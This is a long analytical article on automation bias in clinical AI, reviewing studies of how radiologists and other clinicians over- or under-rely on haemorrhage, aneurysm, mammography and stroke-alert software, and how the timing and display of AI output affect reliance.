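An emergency doctor who calls a specialist about an alert benefits most if the specialist can tell when the alert is wrong. But the specialist has often seen the same alert. If a false alert makes a radiologist more likely to report a bleed, the report will seem to confirm the alert even though the alert helped produce it.

Suppose that radiologists working without software report a bleed on a share r of the scans that don't show one, and that the software raises a false alert on a share f of those scans. Let d be the over-reliance effect, meaning how much more often radiologists report a bleed on the falsely flagged scans because of the alert. Ignoring any mistakes that the software prevents, their false-positive rate with the software is:

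r + f × d

If d is zero, the confirming reading is as good a check as an unaided one. If d is close to 1, nearly every false alert ends up in the report. Over-reliance also makes the radiologist more likely to miss bleeds that the software misses.

### Experiments with diagnostic aids

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes and experience levels given in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

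| Radiologists | Number | Mean experience with mammography | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists with five months' experience did about as well as those with almost 11 years'. The less experienced radiologists were probably following the suggestions closely, since they would be unlikely to match the experts on their own. They also gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. They were more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, which is the closest equivalent to a false alert.

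Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated, on average, fewer than six of the 12 mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. If specialists did that badly with triage alerts, the confirming reading would often fail to correct the AI's errors.

There are good reasons to expect them to do better. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and, as Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate d, because readers who notice mistakes may become more suspicious of the AI. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so d can't be calculated.

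*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a real product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are artery bulges that can burst, on 20 MRI scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked a false aneurysm on ten of the scans, usually where an artery looped or branched.

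Each experience level had three radiologists, so each group gave 30 ratings of the ten false findings. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Radiologists | Certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | Same, with AI | Recommended a follow-up scan, without AI | Same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
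| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

For unnecessary follow-up scans, d was therefore about 40 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists and close to zero among the others. Each group had only three radiologists, so the result for the experts is encouraging but doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most, going from finding 69% of the aneurysms without the software to finding all of them with it. Whether that is worth the extra follow-up scans depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues estimate that, at a prevalence of 2%, only about one in nine AI findings would be real, so false marks would outnumber real aneurysms by much more than they did in the experiment.

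The inexperienced radiologists were residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology experience, and at night the first specialist reading may well come from someone similar. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stockholm emergency hospital where the on-call radiologist is typically a resident. A board-certified radiologist rereads every scan, but up to a few days later. Decisions about emergency treatment there therefore typically rely on a reading by someone from the group that Kim and colleagues found easiest to mislead.

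Later experiments with other kinds of readers have also found over-reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of 7%, and more experienced participants relied on the AI less. In a mammography study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases. Both studies measured how often people changed their minds, so their results are less likely than Dratsch and colleagues' to reflect a chance run of hard images.

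Specialists may also be more sceptical of AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers who saw a first opinion from either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI's lower specificity at the chosen threshold left second readers with more errors to correct.

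### Haemorrhage software in everyday use

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) tested a triage tool in radiologists' ordinary work at a single centre. Neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists read head CTs without the tool in May and June 2021, then read scans with pop-up notifications of suspected bleeds from the end of September to early December.

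| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Scans with a bleed | 735 | 1,368 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Share of reported bleeds that were real | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Mean time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Of these measures, only specificity changed significantly. Judging by the percentages, radiologists reported about 7 false bleeds in the first period and 35 in the second, or roughly 2 and 7 per 1,000 scans without a bleed. We would expect this increase if they occasionally accepted a false alert.

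The formula gives a rough estimate of how often radiologists turned a false alert into a false report. With r at 0.2% and the rate with alerts at 0.7%, f × d is about 0.5%. If the tool wrongly flagged 8% of the scans without a bleed, as CINA did in the Veterans Affairs service, d would be about 6%, or one false alert in 16.

However, it isn't clear that over-reliance caused the extra false reports. The two periods covered different patients, and the extra false reports may have involved scans that the software hadn't flagged. An expert panel reviewed every scan on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, but only some where they agreed. When a radiologist accepts a false alert, the two agree, so the panel could easily have missed the mistake, and d could be higher than 6%. The false reports the panel did find are also more likely to be ones where the software had correctly raised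 no alert, which over-reliance doesn't explain.

The alerts didn't make up for the lower specificity by speeding up reports. One possible reason is that the pop-up window was separate from the radiologists' worklist, a limitation listed in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*. The software also dates from 2021, and newer versions may perform differently.

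A Korean hospital added AI software's output to its radiologists' reading list. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) compared 541 head CTs that two general radiologists read before the change with 415 that they read after it. The radiologists' accuracy didn't change significantly. The list showed a haemorrhage score for each scan, and the radiologists could also see where the software suspected a bleed, so the tool did more than triage.

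The Korean software was wrong on six scans, with two missed bleeds and four false findings, and the radiologists were right on all six. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because radiologists who followed wrong output a third of the time, as in the Milan study, would still have about a 9% chance of getting all six right.

A Moscow study, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), covers many more AI errors than the Korean one. Experts checked 3,409 head CTs from 67 hospitals, and 1,101 of the scans showed a bleed. Three AI products had marked suspected bleeds on the scans, and the hospitals' radiologists could use or ignore this output.

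| | AI alone | Radiologists with access to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 45 | 12 |
| False reports of a bleed | 293 | 4 |

The radiologists accepted at most 1.4% of the AI's false findings, which would be the rate if all four of their false reports were on scans that the AI had wrongly marked. They also found all 45 of the bleeds that the AI missed, so the true rate at which they overlooked such bleeds is unlikely to have been above about 8%. In the British mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, readers overlooked 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed.

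Khoruzhaya and colleagues emphasise that the AI and the radiologists never missed the same bleed, and suggest using AI as a second reader. But chance alone would usually produce this result. If the radiologists' 12 misses had been spread at random across the 1,101 bleeds, an average of only about 0.5 would have been among the 45 that the AI missed. The lack of overlap is consistent with independent errors, but also with radiologists relying slightly too much on the AI.

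The Moscow figures probably overstate somewhat how well the radiologists resisted the AI's mistakes. The experts who decided which scans showed a bleed could see both the radiologist's report and the AI's output, so they may have overlooked faint bleeds that neither had mentioned. Some radiologists may also never have opened the AI's output, so it couldn't have influenced them. The study is still good evidence that, in ordinary practice, radiologists don't copy most of the AI's mistakes on head CT.

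### Scans without an alert

A false alert gives the radiologist a specific finding to check and reject. When the software misses a bleed, nothing draws her attention to the error, so it is harder for her to notice that she is relying too much on the software.

The British experiment found this difference between false and missing prompts. Its readers overlooked many more cancers when the AI had missed them, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they handled false prompts well and maintained good specificity. One possible reason, from eye-tracking data described by AuntMinnieEurope, is that the readers looked less closely at the cancers the software had failed to mark. *Automation bias in action* (2026) reports that their fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) were also shorter on false prompts than without AI, but only by 0.02 seconds.

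Radiologists may be less wary of missed findings because they expect AI products to err toward false alarms. Many participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they showed little concern about what it might miss. The experiment tested only false alarms, so it can't show whether this confidence led them to overlook aneurysms.

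Hospitals that use haemorrhage software show little sign of the same problem. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, who evaluated CINA in the Veterans Affairs service, also measured how long radiologists spent on each scan. Scans without a bleed took an average of 8 minutes 25 seconds before the service adopted the software. Afterwards, scans with neither a bleed nor an alert took 8 minutes 38 seconds. If radiologists had started to skim scans without an alert, we would expect this time to have fallen.

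Radiologists' own accounts are consistent with this. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had used CINA in the same service. Only four said they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly when the AI classified it as negative, and none of them was a neuroradiologist. People may be reluctant to admit this, even anonymously, but the reading times make it more believable that most answered truthfully.

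Neither result rules out omission errors. A radiologist can spend just as long on a scan but pay less attention to the area with the bleed. The evaluation of CINA also treated the radiologist's report as the correct answer, so if a radiologist missed a bleed because there was no alert, the scan would count as correctly unflagged.

A bleed that a triage tool misses can also cause harm through delay, even if the radiologist eventually reads the scan correctly. After the Korean hospital added haemorrhage scores to the reading list, the radiologists almost stopped reading scans in the order they arrived. The correlation between arrival order and reading order fell from 0.61 to 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The typical scan with a bleed moved from about seventh in the day's reading order to first or second.

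The software is meant to change the order in which radiologists read scans, and most patients with a bleed benefit. But a bleed with a low score is likely to move down the list. With the software in use, reports took an average of 870 minutes for scans with a bleed and 1,184 minutes for scans without one. If the radiologists treated a bleed the software missed like any other low-scoring scan, the patient might wait about five hours longer for a report. This could happen even if the radiologists didn't trust the software's diagnosis, as long as they relied on it to choose which scan to read next.

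Specialists who get used to working with the software could also become worse at finding what it misses. The only direct evidence in Sánchez's review comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the endoscopists found an adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, and radiologists may not respond the same way. But if the effect is real and applies to radiologists too, studies done soon after a hospital installs its software will overestimate how well the confirming reading protects patients later.

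### After many false alarms

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after many have turned out to be false or unimportant. The Veterans Affairs service is a good place to look for it, because only about one alert in five there was correct. CINA is a triage tool, but the service's radiologists could view its marks while reading a scan, so they used it partly as a diagnostic aid.

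Of the 65 radiologists surveyed, only 12 thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 19 would recommend keeping the tool. In written comments, they complained about alerts caused by calcification and image artefacts, and about results that arrived after they had finished their reports.

Half of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI's output when it matched their own interpretation, but only two (3%) trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. An alert can change a diagnosis only when it contradicts that impression. If the other 63 dismiss every such alert, the software can still change the order in which they read scans, but it will hardly ever help them find a bleed they would otherwise have missed.

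This distrust is largely justified. Before the radiologist looks, a flagged scan in this service has a 21% chance of showing a bleed. If she reads it and sees nothing, the remaining chance by Bayes' rule is about 3.5% if she is as accurate as the on-call radiologists in Järlevi and colleagues' study, who caught 86% of bleeds. It is about 1.2% if she is as accurate as the board-certified second readers, who caught 95.5%. Both figures assume that the software and the radiologist make independent errors. She is therefore right to think that the alert is probably false, but a 1% to 4% chance is more than enough to justify another look, because it takes a minute and a missed bleed can be fatal.

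The radiologists seem to have taken that second look. In the 2024 evaluation, they spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on scans that the software had falsely flagged, about a minute longer than on scans with neither a bleed nor an alert. Calcification or a blurred image might have slowed them down anyway, but radiologists who had stopped responding to alerts would be unlikely to take longer. In the survey, 20 of the 65 respondents said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, so some radiologists seem to respond to false alerts by doubting themselves more instead of ignoring the software.

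Each false alert adds a minute of reading. At the rate in the Veterans Affairs service, 10,000 scans produce 769 false alerts, which add about 13 hours. Those scans also produce 204 correct alerts, so radiologists spend about four extra minutes on false alerts for every correct one. That time would be well spent if the correct alert got a bleeding patient's scan read half an hour sooner. But in Savage and colleagues' study, where alerts didn't speed up reporting, the extra time would bring no benefit. A third of the radiologists in the survey thought the time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits.

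The closest evidence on how often radiologists ignore a correct alert comes from Moscow, where radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had marked. The AI correctly marked 1,056 bleeds in total, so radiologists failed to report about 1.1% of them. Some radiologists may have seen the mark and dismissed it, which would be under-reliance, while others may not have opened the AI's output.

Järlevi and colleagues' results give an idea of how many bleeds hospitals could miss by ignoring good alerts. The researchers ran three AI products on 3,902 head CTs that radiologists had already read without AI. Of the 176 scans with a bleed, the on-call radiologists had missed 24 and the board-certified second readers had missed 8. The best product, made by Aidoc, flagged 17 of the 24 bleeds that the on-call radiologists missed. It raised 39 false alerts, so about 80% of its alerts were correct.

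The researchers calculate that combining Aidoc with the on-call radiologist would raise sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% without lowering specificity. But this assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct alert and dismisses every false one. Nobody in the study read a scan with AI, and the Veterans Affairs survey suggests that radiologists wouldn't accept every correct alert.

With software as accurate as Aidoc's, under-reliance could do more harm than over-reliance. If radiologists wrongly accepted 6% of its false alerts, the rough estimate from Savage and colleagues' study, they would make about two more false reports across all 3,902 scans. If they dismissed half of the 17 useful alerts, sensitivity would be about 91%, and nearly half of the potential improvement would be lost.

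Hospitals could test for alert fatigue using their own records. If it exists, radiologists should be more likely to miss a correctly flagged bleed shortly after a run of false alerts than after a run of correct ones. Independent experts would need to review the scans, because the radiologists' own reports wouldn't include the bleeds they missed.

### Comparing triage-only tools with diagnostic aids

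Pascal Baltzer suggested limiting automation bias by running AI in the background, only as a triage system. He made the suggestion in an editorial about the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). The idea is plausible because a radiologist who knows only that a scan is urgent still has to search it herself.

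At first sight, the evidence seems to support this. Wrong output misled many radiologists in the experiments with diagnostic aids but very few in hospitals that used haemorrhage software. However, the studies differed in several other ways that could explain the contrast:

- The diagnostic aids gave more than a yes or no. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated system suggested a specific category and could show a heat map, and the software that Kim and colleagues tested marked each suspected aneurysm on the image.
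- The output was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms and half of the aneurysm scans, compared with about 10% of the Moscow head CTs and 1.4% of the Korean ones.
- The experiments took place outside patient care. Radiologists in hospitals can usually look up the patient's history and earlier scans, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone.
- Most of the readers in the mammography experiment had little experience with mammograms. Those in the Korean hospital were board-certified and had read brain scans for ten years.
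- The tasks differed in difficulty. Savage and colleagues' radiologists were right on 99.5% of head CTs without AI, so they had little need of advice, whereas inexperienced radiologists working alone missed 31% of the aneurysms.

These other differences explain the results better than the type of tool does. The software in Moscow and Korea marked suspected bleeds, as a diagnostic aid does, but radiologists rejected nearly all of its errors. The triage tool that Savage and colleagues tested had no noticeable advantage, and radiologists' specificity fell slightly when they used it.

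Mammography shows a similar pattern when research moves from the laboratory to the clinic. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which the readers may have missed, were no more common with AI. Readers may sometimes have followed the AI's mistakes, which these averages wouldn't show, but they can't have done so often enough to cancel out the benefits.

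The clinical results for haemorrhage may not apply to alerts for large vessel occlusion. Radiologists in these studies read head CTs almost perfectly, so they can easily reject a false alert. Telling a blocked artery from a narrowed one can be harder, and people tend to follow advice more when they are unsure. A radiologist who confirms a false occlusion alert may also be the last person to check it before the patient leaves for another hospital.

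None of these studies showed readers the same output under both labels, so they can't isolate the label's effect. Researchers could do so by giving neuroradiologists the same CT angiograms with the same yes-or-no AI results. They would tell half the readers that a positive result means only that the scan should be read first, and the other half that it means the software has found an occlusion. Each reader would also interpret the scans without AI, several weeks before or after reading them with it. The scans should include many false alerts caused by narrowed arteries, the most common kind at UC Irvine.

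Labeling a tool as triage-only rather than as a diagnostic aid may make little difference by itself. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors followed wrong advice about equally often whether they believed it came from an AI or from a radiologist. If radiologists respond the same way to triage and diagnostic labels, the legal distinction will protect patients only to the extent that it changes what the software shows or when.

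## How the timing of the AI output changes reliance

Software can present its result before a clinician has seen the scan, alongside the scan, or after the clinician has recorded a judgement. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 European guide, uses "concurrent reader" for software that shows its result alongside the image and "second reader" for software that radiologists turn on only after reading the scan. A triage alert comes before the clinician sees the image because its purpose is to get someone to open the scan.

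### Anchoring and search

The order matters partly because of anchoring, the tendency for judgements to stay close to the first answer a person sees. When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 40%. She has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so she gave its advice a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach et al., 2026) cites research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3, but family doctors estimating cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of about 0.54.

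A neurologist who opens an angiogram because of an alert anchors on the software's answer rather than on her own first reading. She then has to convince herself that the artery is open, whereas without the alert she would have to convince herself that it is blocked.

AI output can also change how people search an image. In the British mammography experiment, readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' eyes fixed on slightly fewer spots per second in those cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47 without AI. Sensitivity dropped much more than that, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

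When a triage alert doesn't mark the suspected finding on the scan, the clinician has to search for it herself, but she already knows what she is looking for. Radiologists sometimes stop searching once they have found one abnormality, an error that *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* calls satisfaction of search. An alert for a blocked artery could plausibly make this error more likely, because a neurologist who finds the clot she expected may not look for a second problem.

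### Experiments that vary the order

The most detailed comparison comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the output and could then change it. The software was a diagnostic aid that gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%.

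| | AI output with the X-ray | AI output after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because the right answer is less certain for the others. Radiologists who saw the output from the start followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and across all findings the two groups were almost equally accurate (91% and 90%).

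The 60% cut-off allows a more sensitive test, because findings that score just below it should be similar to those just above it, apart from the flag. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored 55% to 59% and 48% of those that scored 60% to 65%, a jump of 28 percentage points. The jump was 15 points for radiologists who judged first. They made nearly all their decisions before seeing any flags, so most of their jump must reflect real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two groups is a rough estimate of how much an early flag swayed radiologists in borderline cases.

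For findings that needed immediate care, it made little difference when radiologists saw the AI output. They reported 67% of the flagged findings when they saw it from the start and 65% when they made their own judgment first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. This is encouraging for emergencies, but the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing their main results.

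Judging first also had a drawback. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI output, including about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. They disagreed with it on about 12% of findings, and it was four percentage points more accurate than they were, so it must have been right in about two-thirds of the disagreements (8 of the 12 percentage points). Judging first seems to have protected these radiologists from the AI's mistakes mainly by leading them to ignore most of its advice.

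Radiologists in a Milan experiment followed wrong AI advice about as often whether they saw it before or after making their own judgement. In the experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories one step away from its real output. When the radiologists saw the suggestion first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct judgement to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%).

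On those figures, reading first gave almost no protection. But the 36% may include readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The Milan radiologists may also have changed their answers more readily because the advice was only one category away from theirs, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes-or-no answer. An occlusion alert also gives a yes-or-no answer, so in that respect the veterinary experiment resembles it more closely.

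*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the AI-second group. That difference could also be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

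The language model did about as well alone as the physicians did with its help, so following its advice usually helped. The trial doesn't report separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong, and its findings may not apply to alerts that are wrong 40% or 80% of the time. The model's second opinions also weren't independent, because the physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Software that analyses only the scan avoids this problem.

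According to the European guide, several older studies of chest imaging found that radiologists read faster with concurrent software than with second-reader software, and performed only minimally worse. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a 2021 review, lists 12 studies of concurrent AI that measured sensitivity, which rose in 11. Specificity rose in five of the eight studies that reported it and fell in the other three, in one case from 91.7% to 83.3%.

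Concurrent marks from people can have a similar effect. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a 2017 lung-screening study, most radiologists found more nodules when they could see radiographers' marks. They also read faster but reported more false findings.

None of these experiments reproduced a triage alert, which can reach a neurologist minutes before she sees the scan. The wait could anchor her more strongly to the AI's finding, because she has time to picture the clot and start making arrangements. It could also weaken the anchoring if she uses the time to ask about the patient's symptoms.

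### The gap before the confirming reading

The time people have to act on an alert before a specialist confirms or rejects it may also affect reliance. At UC Irvine, the radiologist's result took an average of 22 minutes with the software in place, but times varied widely.

Night staffing affects who gives that first reading. At the Stockholm hospital described earlier, the on-call radiologist is typically a resident, and a board-certified colleague may not reread the scan for days. Clinicians there may get a first reading quickly, but the emergency is often over before they get the more reliable one.

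A radiologist in another city can shorten the wait between the alert and a specialist's reading if the hospital would otherwise have nobody awake to read the scan, or lengthen it if the scan joins a queue from many hospitals. She is also less able to examine the patient or ask the emergency doctor a quick question, so she has less information to weigh against the alert.

Before the radiologist reads the scan, other clinicians pass the alert's finding to one another. The emergency doctor tells the neurologist that the software found an occlusion, the neurologist calls the thrombectomy team, and someone phones the radiologist to ask for a quick confirmation. By the time she opens the scan, she may have heard about the clot from three people who are all relying on the same alert, and she may mistake this for independent agreement. The preparations for thrombectomy could also influence her, since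 people find it hard to reverse a decision once they have invested in it, according to research that Fogliato and colleagues review.

Agreement between the final report and the alert can't show how often radiologists anchor on the AI's result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) analyses hospital data on pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists reported a clot in 84.1% of the scans in which the AI had found one, and no clot in 97.2% of those in which it hadn't. Accurate software and accurate radiologists would agree about that often even if the radiologists never saw the AI's result. To detect anchoring, a hospital would also need to record what radiologists thought before they saw it.

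A long gap makes early action more valuable, but it also gives a mistake more time to turn into an ambulance journey.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues also tested whether their 28 pathology experts deferred more to the AI when rushed. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the 20 images, both when they worked alone and when they repeated the task with AI two weeks later.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
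|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19 points | 28 points |

Time pressure didn't make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors were larger. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference in error size is suggestive at best.

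The weights probably overstate how much the AI influenced the experts. Anyone who judges a difficult image twice, two weeks apart, will give slightly different answers. When the second answer is closer to the truth, it will usually be closer to the AI's estimate too, even if the expert ignored the AI. The countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate, which could explain some of the extra weight they gave the AI under time pressure.

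*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that rushed experts also become less selective about when they follow the AI. They tended to follow it more when its estimate was close to their own, but this tendency weakened under time pressure, and their confidence fell. Results on time pressure vary in studies outside medicine, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

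The FDA's concern that urgency makes automation bias worse is therefore plausible but not well established. A ten-second countdown is also an odd substitute for a stroke call, in which the neurologist has a few minutes but knows that the patient is losing brain tissue. An experiment could simulate a stroke call more closely by giving neurologists several calls at once.

### An independent look before the alert

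The obvious remedy is for clinicians to look at the scan briefly and commit to an answer before they open the alert. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* repeats a similar recommendation that radiologists read a patient's earlier reports only after interpreting the new images, so that one radiologist's mistake doesn't carry over to the next. The Milan researchers also suggest that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading.

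The experiments give only modest support for having clinicians make their own judgment before they see the AI output. Veterinary radiologists who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong, but they made little use of it when it was right. In the Milan experiment, doing a first reading without the AI barely helped.

Clinicians who read an image correctly may still follow a wrong AI output when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, residents saw incorrect AI risk estimates for mammograms. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed their management plan to follow the AI. A neurologist who reads a scan independently should therefore record what she would do as well as what she sees, for example "no occlusion, no transfer".

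When the AI agrees with people, it can also make them more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked residents why they had revised their first reading after seeing the AI's output. When they had changed only their confidence, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

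An independent look fits best when a stroke specialist can open the images on her phone, but the notification already reveals the AI's result. A hospital could solve this by notifying her about every stroke angiogram and showing the AI's result only after she has chosen "occlusion", "no occlusion" or "unsure". At UC Irvine, this would have meant 321 notifications instead of about 85. Most would have been for patients without an occlusion, so she might start to ignore the notifications.

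Looking at the scan would take perhaps a minute, compared with the 11 minutes that the alert system saved in Houston. Often it needn't delay anything. The symptoms of the woman who cannot speak or move her right arm are reason enough to call the thrombectomy team, so the neurologist can call first and look at the scan while the team is travelling. For the patient with mild dizziness, the neurologist should look at the scan before calling anyone.

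An emergency doctor who can't interpret an angiogram can still record how strongly the symptoms suggest an occlusion. Doing this during the software's analysis, which took a few minutes in Houston, adds no delay and gives her a starting probability that the alert hasn't influenced.

Radiologists can read a scan before opening the AI's result, and a record that they read it both before and after seeing the result may matter if the case reaches court. However, a scan's position at the top of the worklist can reveal that the software flagged it. The position reveals less if the hospital also moves scans up for other reasons, such as a request from the stroke team.

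In a long queue, requiring an independent look at a scan before anyone receives the alert would defeat the alert's purpose, because without it the scan might go unopened for hours. At the Korean hospital, scans with a bleed waited an average of more than 14 hours for a report, even with the software.

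## How the display of the AI output changes reliance

Software can deliver the same result in different ways. It can change the order of a radiologist's reading list without notifying her, or it can draw a box around a suspected bleed and add a score and a written explanation. The table lists six forms of output, starting with the one that conveys the least information. Many products combine several.

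| Form of output | What it conveys | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reordering | Only the scan's place in the list | The whole scan, as usual |
| Visible flag | That the software suspects a particular condition | The whole scan, with no particular spot to look at |
| Preview image | The flag, with a compressed scan or a few selected images | The images in the preview |
| Box or heatmap | Which part of the image led to the result | Whether that part looks abnormal |
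| Probability score | How likely the condition is, according to the software | Whether the score fits the symptoms |
| Written explanation | Findings or reasons in words | Each stated finding, against the scan |

More detail gives the clinician more to check, but it can also make a wrong result more convincing.

### Silent reordering and visible flags

Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023) searched the literature up to September 2021 for *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*. They found two studies in which hospitals used haemorrhage-detection software to prioritise head CTs before radiologists read them. The radiologists could see the software's flags in one study but not in the other.

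The silent version ran at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, in early 2017. In *Advanced machine learning in action*, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018) applied their own software to 347 routine scans of inpatients and outpatients. When the software detected a bleed, it changed the scan's priority from "routine" to "stat" (urgent). It upgraded 94 scans, and radiologists reported a bleed on 60 of them (64%). The median wait for an interpretation was 19 minutes for upgraded scans and 512 minutes for the rest.

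Radiologists who opened the 34 falsely upgraded scans knew that the scans were marked "stat", but not that software suspected a bleed. The label may have made them look harder, but it didn't suggest a diagnosis, so reordering scans without showing the AI's finding should prevent most commission errors. The study can't confirm this, because it used the radiologists' reports as the correct answer and rechecked only the 34 that disagreed with an upgrade.

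Hiding the AI's flags can also leave bleeds undetected. A neuroradiologist who reread those 34 scans, without knowing the purpose of the study, found a probable bleed on four. If that rereading was correct, the first radiologists had missed four of the 64 bleeds that the software caught, or about 6%. A visible flag might have prompted them to look again.

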